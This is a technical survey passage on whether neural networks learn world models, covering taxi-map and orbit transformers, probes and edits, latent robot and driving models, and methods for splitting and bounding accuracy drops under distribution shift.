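In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the internals of the same taxi models and reached a different conclusion about the random-walk model. They estimated a direction for each intersection by averaging the model's internal numbers whenever the taxi was there and subtracting the overall average. These directions let them read the taxi's current position correctly at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. Given the model's internal numbers and a turn, another set of probes identified the next intersection 89% of the time, so the model also encodes how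 the streets connect.

They then edited the position to make the model act as if the taxi were somewhere else. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the model chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new place. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when the edit used the directions of random intersections. By the definition above, this is good evidence that the network uses a world model.

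A model with a good map can still give routes that imply an impossible one, which Beckmann and colleagues attribute to how the model tracks the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make another intersection more active, and the model may then choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual location. Most of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to be represented by similar directions.

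The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. These states make up 0.1% of states on ordinary held-out trips and 5.4% on the test trips, but they account for 57% of the illegal moves. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of test trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

This explanation does not account for the roughly 43% of illegal moves that occurred in other states, or for the similarly incoherent maps that Vafa and colleagues report when they chose starts and destinations as in the training data. Their corrupted-route comparison may also have been too lenient, because they changed single moves and left the rest of the route correct, while a model that tracks its position incorrectly may give several directions from the wrong place.

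Beckmann and colleagues also show that compression scores can mislead. In their implementation, a pair of routes to the same intersection passes only if, after both routes, the model gives every move in 30 sampled continuations a probability above 1%. In all 146 pairs the researchers inspected, the model had encoded the correct intersection at the end of both routes, but 94 pairs failed because the model lost track of its location during the continuations. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the routes fixed lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17. The score can also be too high. Very early in training, a smaller model scored 0.40 when only 1.8% of its trips stayed on the map, because two routes can also lead to the same wrong continuations.

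In the basic model trained on shortest routes, by contrast, the averaged directions gave a reliable position for only 13% of intersections. A fitted probe identified 92% of positions correctly, but editing the model along the probe's directions worked in only about 20% of scenes, compared with 35% for the averaged directions. This is the clearest case of a probe giving too favourable a picture, because the 92% alone would have suggested that the model contained a map.

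Both kinds of model fail on trips unlike those in training, but they need different repairs. The random-walk model applies a correct method for tracking position too broadly, and more long trips in the training data would probably help. The shortest-route model learned directions that are valid on the routes it saw, but not the map it would need to recover from a wrong turn. Its training trips contained no wrong turns, so it needs training on different kinds of trips.

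An edit can also fail even when the model encodes the information being tested. As a smaller random-walk model trained, probes of its street connections improved from 72% to 83%, while the success rate of an edit meant to test the same connections fell from 59% to 32%. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the edit supplied only one past position and that the model had come to rely on several. They treat a successful edit as sufficient but not necessary evidence that the model encodes the streets.

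### Imagining the effects of actions

Many robot planning systems encode the current camera image and then use a learned transition function to predict the states that different actions would produce. A probe may read the current state accurately from the encoding even if the transition function predicts the effects of actions incorrectly.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tests for this in three stages. A probe must first recover a chosen quantity from real encoded states. It must then detect the real effect of an action by comparing the encoded states before and after it. Vakalis compares the model's predicted effect with the real one only if both checks succeed, because otherwise a bad score could come from the probe rather than the model.

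The main test used Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and measured how accurately a model predicts the effect of different motor commands on the robot's torso speed over five steps. The scores are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for predicting no effect. In three trained copies of LeWorldModel, the probe recovered the current speed with an R² of about 0.6. But the imagined effects of the commands scored between −6.33 and −3.36, far worse than predicting no effect.

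In the imagined states, the overall change in the model's internal numbers pointed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 means the same direction. But the part of the change that encodes speed was nearly unrelated to the true effect and about twice as large as it should have been. A general measure of similarity between imagined and real states would not have revealed this problem. These results call for some caution because the probe measured effects poorly, scoring only 0.13 to 0.20 even with real states after the action.

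This severe failure did not recur in a second family of models. Vakalis tested five separately trained copies of PreJEPA on the same robot, and their predicted effects scored between −0.005 and 0.064. These copies underestimated the effects instead of distorting them, but all scored below the probe's reading of the real outcome, which scored about 0.39. On another task, spinning an object with a simulated finger, one of three LeWorldModel copies failed severely and the other two had positive scores. Every group that passed the preliminary checks lost some accuracy, but the severity varied even between copies of the same system. The study measures one quantity in each of two tasks and does not show that the errors lead to worse plans.

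Part of Vakalis's work suggests that the usual training measure can miss such errors. Among five sizes of another system, TD-MPC2, those that predicted the robot's movements less accurately also earned less reward when controlling it. Yet all five had similarly small errors in predicting the reward itself. The largest model had one of the lowest reward-prediction errors but the worst predictions of movement, and its performance collapsed. The comparison covers only five related models on one task, which is too little to establish a general result.

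Information can also fade as a model predicts further ahead. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, studied a driving model in the CARLA simulator. Right after the model received a camera image, a probe detected obstacles ahead with an AUROC of 0.85. This fell to 0.79 after one predicted step and 0.71 after 15. The system avoided all 28 obstacles when the researchers gave it the obstacles' coordinates. When they withheld the coordinates on one of the routes, it avoided none of nine.

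The system had a built-in warning signal based on disagreement among five copies of part of its transition function. The signal distinguished scenes with obstacles from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.52, about as well as guessing. The five copies had lost the information in the same way, so their predictions still agreed.

The researchers tested only one trained model, and the loss of information probably doesn't fully explain the collisions. An AUROC of 0.71 is still well above chance, and the researchers removed six forms of help at once. They also trained the probe only on states that followed a real image, so it may read imagined states less accurately. They argue that a fixed mismatch would cause one drop at the first step, not a continuing decline. But the mismatch could grow as imagined states drift from real ones. Training a new probe on imagined states would show how much of the information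 is gone.

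## A test case: models trained on planetary orbits

A taxi model can only be right or wrong about a map, but a model of planetary orbits can also predict well for different reasons. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Freeborn recounts that Kepler gave up combining circles and looked for one simple curve that could generate the observations. Later in the century, Isaac Newton explained the ellipse by a force,

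F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Both accounts give a planet's future position, but Newton's also covers moons, falling objects and planets that pull on each other.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

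On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Planets move so little between observations that predicting no movement would already score about 0.998, but the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that baseline's one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other and calculated each planet's position by solving Kepler's equation, which gives where a planet is on its ellipse at a given time. Every training orbit was therefore an exact ellipse, apart from rounding. A network could have predicted all of these orbits using only Kepler's ellipses, so accurate predictions of position could not show whether this network had learned Newton's law.

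### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues looked for Newton's law by testing how the network learns a new task, a method they call an inductive bias probe. They fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on a small dataset whose outputs depend only on the true state, then recorded its predictions for other inputs. Many functions fit a small dataset, so these predictions can't be scored against a single right answer. But if the network's inductive bias follows the true state, its predictions should too, whichever dataset it was fine-tuned on.

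The simplest version has a finite number of states and outputs of 0 or 1. Let φ(x) be the true state for input x, and m_D(x) the network's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two measures are

R-IB = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]
D-IB = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)],

with probabilities taken over random datasets and random pairs of inputs. R-IB measures whether the network *respects* state by treating inputs in the same state alike. D-IB measures whether it *distinguishes* inputs in different states.

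Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line, and R and L move it one step right or left. The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR ends at position 3. Someone gives each position a random label, fine-tunes the network on a few labelled sequences, and repeats this with four sets of labels. The network might then predict:

| Dataset | R (position 2) | RRL (position 2) | RR (position 3) |
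|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The predictions for R and RRL agree in three of the four datasets, so R-IB is 0.75. The predictions for RR agree with those for the other two sequences in five of eight comparisons, so D-IB is 1 − 5/8, or 0.375. A network that followed the positions perfectly would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of about 0.5, because random labels for two positions match half the time. A network that always predicted 0 would also have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0, which is why the probe needs both measures. The published scores use a different scale, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

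An orbit's state consists of relative positions, velocities and masses, which are all continuous quantities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each with a different weighted sum of these quantities as its output. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on each dataset, then measured how far apart the copies' predictions were, on average, for each pair of orbits. These distances poorly matched those of an oracle, a simple model with direct access to the true state. The network often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

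Part of this mismatch could arise because the planet's positions contain little information about its mass. A planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same path whatever its own mass, while the oracle receives that mass directly. But the team also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies move and their motion does reveal the masses. They made the test easier by showing the network two outputs from each trajectory before it predicted the rest, but its predictions still did not follow the Newtonian state.

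### Five laws of gravity

In the next test, the team fine-tuned the network to predict force on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's unknown mass. The predicted forces were still poor, often with the wrong direction or magnitude. An oracle that averaged the forces of the two most similar known states did well.

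They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Here the formulas could use addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions. It found m₁m₂/r² all five times from the oracle's predictions, but five different formulas from the network's, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of those five formulas do not contain the distance, r.

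Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that its predictions follow no short law. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same pool of test systems, and if no short formula fits the predictions well, the search may return a different bad one each time. The oracle's results show that the search can find Newton's law.

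For the pairs of bodies with comparable masses, the search returned m₁/eʳ. The force this formula predicts does weaken with distance, but much too fast. When the distance doubles from 10 to 20 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), the true force falls to a quarter of its value, while the predicted force falls to about 1/22,000.

In a small additional test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also mostly failed to fill in missing force values. The prompt did not tell them that the numbers were forces, and newer models have since replaced all three.

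### Boards with the same legal moves

When the team applied the same probe to Othello, they got a clearer idea of what a network might follow instead of the true state. A transformer trained on Othello games almost always made legal moves, but scored only 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer of the same design with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84.

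The trained network had nevertheless learned something useful about the board. After further training to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the network without Othello training. A network with a low probe score can therefore have a large advantage on a new task.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the network was grouping boards by their legal moves, since it had trained only to predict moves. Different boards can allow the same moves, so the researchers computed D-IB separately for pairs with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 on the others, so it was more likely to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same moves. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructions often had discs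 of the wrong colour but still implied the correct set of legal moves.

This is consistent with the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board, because a network can contain information it does not readily use when learning a new task. Grouping boards by their legal moves is a valid pattern for choosing a move, but using it to count discs applies it too broadly.

### Why the original network had a poor map of space

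In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford propose an explanation for the failure on orbits, starting with the 7,000 bins. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, which are random when training begins. Two neighbouring bins therefore start out as unrelated as two on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network has to learn their order from the data.

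Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to these lists in the original trained network, and it recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using the probe's coordinates, it appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Newton's force depends on distance, and they argue that a network with such a poor map cannot compute distances reliably.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the network predicted positions almost perfectly and so must have had more precise information about space than the probe found in its first layer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might exist in a nonlinear form. But their smaller experiments do show that finer bins make learning harder. On simple sine waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much training data for an equally good map.

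The alternative is to give the network the coordinates themselves. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to accumulating errors. To predict far ahead, a network has to use its own predictions as inputs, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies away. They reduced this problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct answer exact, which taught the network to recover from small errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins at every training set size they tried.

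### Ellipses from a long history, forces from a short one

Whether a network trained on continuous coordinates learned Newton's law depended on how many past positions it received as input. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different limits on this number, then used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, such as its length and width. The table gives the R² of the probes.

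| Past positions visible | Ellipse parameters | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Newton's laws explain why two positions can be enough. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position, with the star at the origin, and a is its acceleration, the force divided by its mass. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, a = −r/|r|³ and Δt = 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration is (−1, 0), so the last term subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate and gives (0.980, 0.199), which is the true next position to three decimal places. A network that sees only two positions can predict well by computing this term, and the term is proportional to the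 force.

With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. This approach was better at predicting many steps ahead than the network that represented force most accurately, probably because fitting a long stretch of orbit averages out small errors.

The simulations are also limited because every star has the same mass. From two positions, a network can work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how heavy its star is. If the star were four times as heavy, the acceleration would be four times as large, but a network that saw the same two positions would make the same prediction. Its pattern for force is therefore valid only for the star mass in its training data, whereas Newton's law holds for any mass. In the systems Vafa and colleagues used, star masses varied by a factor of ten, so a network trained on them would need at least three positions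 to estimate the acceleration.

### A true pattern and five false ones

The ellipse correctly describes every orbit in both sets of simulations, and real planets follow it closely when only their star pulls on them strongly. Using it for several large planets that pull on each other would apply it too broadly. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu similarly notes that continuing an ellipse fails for chaotic motion, while Newton's laws cover both elliptical and chaotic motion. Newton's laws themselves become inaccurate at speeds close to that of light.

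The five force formulas are incorrect patterns. Gravity does not depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass in any kind of solar system, and the formulas failed on systems drawn from the same source as the fine-tuning data, so narrowing their scope would not make them correct.

One network can produce both kinds of pattern because the force formulas describe its predictions after fine-tuning, not how it predicted positions before. The force formulas are not worth keeping for any purpose, but a developer could keep the ellipse for undisturbed planets and cover the rest by training on systems whose bodies pull strongly on each other. Liu similarly recommends more varied training tasks.

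### How much the reply changes

The reply shows that an ordinary transformer can represent Newtonian force. Two changes not specific to gravity were enough for a linear probe to recover the force almost perfectly: continuous coordinates with noise, and a short history.

The study by Liu and colleagues is consistent with the main result of Vafa and colleagues and partly confirms it. When given the long history that transformers normally use, the new networks also predicted orbits accurately without representing force well. Liu and colleagues did not rerun the inductive bias probe, so their work does not show whether a network with a short history would learn new force problems better. Liu writes that the original transformer was learning Kepler's laws, but the evidence comes from new networks trained on continuous coordinates. The group examined the original network's map of space but did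 not report probing that network for ellipses.

The reply also relies on probes alone, so the networks may not use the force that the probes found. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, found such a case with energy, which stays constant along an orbit. They trained a linear probe on a network that predicted the next state of a simulated planet, and the probe recovered the energy with an R² of 0.80. But when they replaced the encoded energy with the value from another state, the prediction did not change to match (the correlation was −0.02). A network is more likely to use force than energy, since the next position depends directly on force. But Liu and colleagues did not edit the force in their networks to see whether the predictions changed to match.

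*From Observation to Insight* (2026) still cites the original result as evidence that models often fail to learn real mechanisms, and not merely that they are hard to interpret. This fairly describes the original network's force predictions, but the reply shows that the outcome depends a good deal on how developers encode space and how much history they give the network.

### Later tests

The closest later replication, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, November 2026), supports Vafa and colleagues. Its transformer was nearly the same size and used the same 7,000 bins, but was trained on only 100,000 systems, each with one star and one planet. The team fine-tuned it on 25 force values from each of 16 orbits. The predicted force directions had an average cosine of 0.337 with the true ones, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 a right angle. On a different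 orbit, predicting the same direction at every point scored 0.39.

The best of nine versions reached 0.544. It predicted changes in the planet's position relative to its star, and it was also trained to predict how its own internal numbers for the planet would change from one observation to the next. A version trained on true forces from the start scored only 0.280. All these force scores come from one trained copy of each version, so their ranking is uncertain.

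Christou and colleagues also found that a network can forecast better without representing forces better. In one comparison, adding information about how the two bodies move relative to each other cut the average squared error in position by more than two thirds. But linear probes of acceleration were still almost useless, with an error of about 0.99 for both versions, where always predicting zero acceleration gives 1. This is only a partial replication, because these networks were trained on a hundredth as many systems as the original and made much worse forecasts. The replication also kept the bins, so it did not test whether the continuous networks of Liu and colleagues would adapt better to force problems.

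None of these tests shows how far a learned law extends. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) note in *LAWFUL* that no method published before theirs checked whether the part of a network that computes a physical law does so over the law's whole range. They tried their method on a network that predicts radar signals from people's movements, increasing the speed of the movements up to the limit the radar can measure. An equivalent test for the networks that take two positions as input would have to include stars of different masses.

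## Measuring the gap from errors and from distance to past cases

Researchers could search a network for Newton's law because they had simulated the orbits and knew which law governed them. Developers who model employment or pneumonia have no known law to compare their model with, but they do have the inputs, the model's predictions and, for some cases, the outcomes. If the model has done worse in a new place, they can use its errors to estimate how much of the drop comes from a different mix of inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. If they have no outcomes yet, they can still measure how far the new cases lie from the training cases.

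### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Models often do worse in use than in testing. Cai and colleagues mention that a sepsis model used in hundreds of American hospitals performed well below its vendor's claims. Their method splits such a drop in performance into three parts.

Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on cases with input x from the training source P, and let R_Q(x) be the same average for the later source Q. The overall error on P is the average of R_P(x) over the inputs in P, and likewise for Q.

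The obvious way to separate the effects of an input shift and a relation shift is to change one thing at a time. But nobody can compare R_P(x) with R_Q(x) for an input that occurs in only one source. Cai and colleagues therefore introduce a shared mix of inputs, S, which contains only inputs found in both. The total rise in error, E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P], is then the sum of three terms:

- The mix term, E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], is large if the inputs that the two sources share were already hard for the model in training.
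- The relation term, E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P], is large if the model does worse on the same inputs because different outcomes now go with them.
- The new-case term, E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

The averages over S cancel when the terms are added, so the split is exact for any choice of S. Cai and colleagues choose

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)),

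where p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the two sources. This gives an input a large share only if it is common in both.

Suppose there are three types of case.

| Type | Share in training | Later share | Error in training source | Later error | Share in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 2/3 |
| B | 20% | 40% | 30% | 40% | 1/3 |
| C | 0% | 20% | none seen | 50% | 0 |

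The formula for S gives 0.8 × 0.4/1.2 ≈ 0.27 for type A and 0.2 × 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.13 for type B, so S has twice as many A cases as B cases. The model's error is 14% on the training mix. On the shared mix, it is 16.7% with the training error rates and 20% with the later ones. On the later mix, it is 30%. The 16-point rise therefore splits into a mix term of 2.7 points, a relation term of 3.3 and a new-case term of 10.

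Type C accounts for only 5 of the 10 points. Without it, the later cases would be half A and half B, and the error would be 25%. The other 5 points arise because type B is more common in the later cases than in the shared mix. A shared mix of half A and half B would also be legitimate, and it would split the same 16 points into 6, 5 and 5. Cai and colleagues say the division between the mix term and the new-case term can be somewhat arbitrary, though in practice their conclusions depended little on which of several formulas they used.

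Real inputs rarely fall into three types, so p(x) and q(x) are hard to estimate directly. Cai and colleagues instead train a second classifier to predict, from the inputs alone, which source a case came from. In an even mixture of the two sources, a type B case came from Q with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and a type A case with probability one third. Weighting each training case by its probability of having come from Q gives the training cases the proportions of S. The later cases are weighted by their probability of having come from P. Together, these weights give the most emphasis to cases that the classifier cannot confidently assign to either source. The method needs outcomes for some later cases, but it can work with far fewer than developers would need to train a new model.

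### Employment in two states

The table shows how Cai and colleagues split the drop for three models that predict whether someone has a job. Each estimate has a standard error of at most 1.3 points.

| Training cases | Later cases | Mix term | Relation term | New-case term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| People aged 25 or under | All ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
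| All ages, with too many aged 25 or under | All ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The West Virginia model's accuracy drops from 70% in its own state to 61% in Maryland, and about three quarters of that drop falls in the relation term. The researchers caused this deliberately by leaving education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so two people with identical inputs could have different chances of a job in the two states. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

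The original pattern was therefore true, but the researchers applied it too broadly. It held for people with West Virginia's levels of education, much as the pendulum rule held under the Earth's gravity. Recording education was enough to repair the model because education, unlike gravity in the pendulum timings, varied among the training cases.

The models trained mostly or entirely on young people needed other fixes. For the model trained only on people aged 25 or under, almost all the loss in accuracy came from kinds of people missing from its training data. Training on people of all ages raised its accuracy from 66% to 73%. The data for the model trained mostly on young people already included some older people, and giving them more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without any new data.

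### Why the terms do not identify the kind of failure

A large relation term or a large new-case term could mean either that the model learned a shortcut that no longer works, or that it learned a true pattern and someone applied it beyond its limits.

| Failure | Adds to the relation term | Adds to the new-case term |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | A hospital opens a respiratory ward, so its metal token goes with a different pneumonia rate | Another hospital uses a token that the network has never seen |
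| True pattern applied too broadly | A pendulum of familiar length swings on the Moon | Someone uses a wind curve learned on masts at an airliner's cruising height |

The columns differ in whether the inputs include what changed. The person who timed the pendulum recorded its length but not the strength of gravity, so a pendulum of the same length on the Moon has the same input but a different outcome. If they had recorded gravity, the pendulum on the Moon would have a new input, and the same loss would be counted in the new-case term.

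Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, list further reasons for a changed relation, including differences in measurement error, in the definition of the outcome, and in unrecorded variables. Their method breaks parts of the drop down by variable. In their example, a team has trained a program on patients in general to predict who will return to hospital, and wants to use it for patients with heart failure. If a few diagnosis codes account for much of the drop, the team can check whether patients with heart failure really have those illnesses more often or whether doctors document them differently. A difference in documentation would point to a shortcut, and a difference in illness to a true pattern with limits. The method can identify which variables to investigate, but someone who knows the hospital has to find out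 which explanation is correct.

The method also requires the sources to share some inputs, which is a problem for images. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify hospitals was almost never wrong, so the shared mix of two such hospitals is nearly empty if the input is the whole film. Cai and colleagues allow coarser descriptions of the input, such as a few recorded features or the model's internal representation, but the size of each term then depends on the description. The error must also be an average over single cases, which rules out AUROC, the usual measure for X-ray networks, because AUROC compares pairs of cases.

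### An upper limit on later error

The three terms explain a drop that has already happened. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved how large the later error can be at most. For yes-or-no outcomes and any rule f from a fixed set of candidates,

err_Q(f) ≤ err_P(f) + ½d(P, Q) + λ.

Here err_P(f) and err_Q(f) are the shares of cases from P and Q that f gets wrong. λ is the lowest sum of the two errors that any single candidate rule achieves. The distance d compares only inputs. Any two candidate rules disagree on some share of the inputs from P and some share of the inputs from Q. The largest difference between these two shares, over all pairs of rules, is ½d.

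To prove the bound, let g be the rule that achieves λ. Whenever f is wrong on a later case, either g is wrong too or f and g disagree, so err_Q(f) is at most err_Q(g) plus their rate of disagreement on Q. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on P. On P, f and g can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most err_P(f) + err_P(g). Adding these up gives the bound.

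The bound is often far above the real error. In the example with types A, B and C, suppose every rule gives a single answer for each type, and the model always gives the likelier one. Two rules that disagree only on type A disagree on 80% of the training cases and 40% of the later ones, so ½d is 40%. No other rule has a lower error than the model on either source, so λ is 14% + 30%, or 44%. The bound is then 14% + 40% + 44%, or 98%, while the later error is 30%.

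Ben-David and colleagues found something similar with Amazon product reviews, which their models had to classify as favourable or unfavourable. They estimated the distance between product types by training a classifier to tell them apart, much as Cai and colleagues later did with their sources. Between book and clothing reviews, the distance alone was above one half, which made the bound useless for predicting the error rate. But models trained on more distant reviews made more errors on clothing, so the theory was more useful for ranking sources than for predicting error rates.

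Each part of the bound relates differently to the distinction between incorrect and overextended patterns. A low err_P(f) on fresh cases rules out only a pattern that arose by chance.

If λ is small, some candidate rule works in both places, and a model that fails has learned a different one. In the stars-and-moons experiment of Geirhos and colleagues, a rule based on shape would have worked for both arrangements, but the network learned location. Its error rose from almost zero to about one half once the shapes moved, so the bound implies that ½d was at least about one half. The shape rule and the location rule agree on all the training pictures and disagree on about half of the later ones, which anyone with both rules could have found without labels for the later pictures. So when some candidate rule works well in both places, a large rise in error must come with a large distance, whether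 the model learned a shortcut or applied a true pattern too broadly.

If λ is large, no candidate works in both places. The candidates may be too simple, like a straight line for a curve, or they may lack an input such as gravity. Outcomes may also mean something different in the new place. Choosing another candidate from the same set will not help, so developers need more complex candidates, more inputs or a separate model for each place.

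Nobody can estimate λ without outcomes from the later source. Ben-David and colleagues observe that someone with enough of those outcomes would not need to adapt the old model. They treated λ as negligible for the reviews, because people praise books and clothes in much the same words.

λ can be large even when the two sources look alike. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the cases are positions along a line. The training cases are at 1, 3, 5 and so on, all with the outcome "no", and the later cases are at 0, 2, 4 and so on, all with the outcome "yes". The candidate rules answer "yes" below some cut-off and "no" above it. With 1,000 cases from each source, any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of each source's cases, so ½d is 0.1%. But a rule that fits the training cases perfectly gets at least 99.9%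 of the later ones wrong.

This is not a relation shift in the usual sense, because no position occurs in both sources with different outcomes. Someone who knows only the outcomes at odd positions cannot tell this world from one in which the even positions are also "no". The example is artificial, but the difficulty is general. The paper proves that, without outcomes from the later source, a small distance and an unchanged relation are not enough for any learning method to guarantee success.

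### How far a new case lies from the training cases

A guarantee may be unrealistic, but in practice a measure of distance is useful if the model makes more mistakes on distant cases.

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) tested this in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* on a network that detects breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. They trained it on small images of tissue from one Dutch hospital. Its AUROC was 0.98 on new slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 images from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently.

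Their measure uses the list of 512 numbers that the network computes for each image just before its answer. They scale each list to length 1, take the average distance from a new image's list to those of its k nearest training images, and divide by √2, the greatest distance possible between two such lists. A score of 0 means the new image's scaled list is identical to those of its k nearest training images. A score of 1 means it has nothing in common with the list of any training image.

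With k = 10, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for images that the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. These scores correspond to angles of roughly 9 and 15 degrees between lists. The misclassified images tended to be further from the training cases, but the two groups overlapped a good deal. A hospital that rejected every answer with a score above 0.21 would lose a tenth of the correct answers and catch fewer than half of the mistakes.

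Some of this information was already available from the network's confidence. Among correct answers, the score had a rank correlation of −0.85 with confidence (k = 100). One reason may be that the training images form two dense arcs, one for each diagnosis, with a gap between them. An image in the gap is both far from the training cases and hard to assign to either diagnosis. For this network, the distance may therefore add little information beyond the confidence. All the scores come from one trained copy of the network.

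### Prediction and accommodation

Pizzochero and Ratti also use the score in an argument about whether such a network predicts anything. Philosophers of science say that a theory accommodates a fact it was built to entail, and predicts a fact it entails without having been built to do so. General relativity predicted that the Sun bends starlight. A theory tuned to reproduce the observed bending would have deserved less credit.

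Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most of a network's correct outputs are closer to accommodation than to prediction, even on test images it has never seen. They reason that training selects a network for the patterns in its training images, not for the individual images. A new image from the same hospital contains the same tumour and staining patterns, so a correct answer accommodates patterns that were already in the training images. An image from the second hospital shares the tumour patterns but not the staining, so a correct answer is partly a prediction. A pure prediction would need an image that shares no patterns with the training images, and the network could get that right only by luck.

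They checked this on ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million parameters. They took 300 proteins whose database entries date from 2026, about five years after the model's training data, hid 15% of each protein's amino acids and had the model predict them. The 5,583 correct predictions had a median score of 0.17 with k = 10. They computed the scores against only 10,000 sequences of the kind the model had trained on, and using the complete set could only lower the median.

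Pizzochero and Ratti argue that this reasoning does not reduce general relativity's success to accommodation, even though gravity was already at work in Einstein's data, because principles from outside the data also constrained the theory. One was the equivalence principle, which treats the effects of gravity and acceleration as locally indistinguishable. The constraints on a network, by contrast, are generic and would be the same for tumours as for traffic signs.

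Their conclusion depends more on this argument than on the scores, because the scale has no point at which accommodation turns into prediction, and the wrong answers (median 0.19) also lie near the accommodation end. But the argument explains why some correct answers are better evidence than others. A network that relied on the first hospital's staining could do just as well on new slides from that hospital, so a network's success at the second hospital is better evidence that it has learned something about tumours.

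### The area of applicability

Ecologists often map soil or wildlife across a whole continent from a few hundred field sites, so they need to know where a map stops being reliable. In *Predicting into unknown space*, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) use distance to define the area where it is reliable, which they call the area of applicability. They scale each input, such as rainfall, by its standard deviation and multiply it by its importance to the model, measured by how much the error grows when they shuffle that input's values. Using these weighted inputs, they divide the distance from a new place to the nearest training site by the average distance between training sites, which gives the new place's dissimilarity index. In their illustration, a new point is 114 units from its nearest training point and the training points are on average 124 units apart, so the index is 0.92.

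Developers set the boundary through cross-validation, in which they divide the training sites into groups and test each group with a model fitted to the others. They compute the same index for every training site, comparing it only with sites from other groups, and use the highest value as the boundary after removing outliers. New places below that value differ no more from the training data than the tested sites did, so the model's measured error should apply to them on average.

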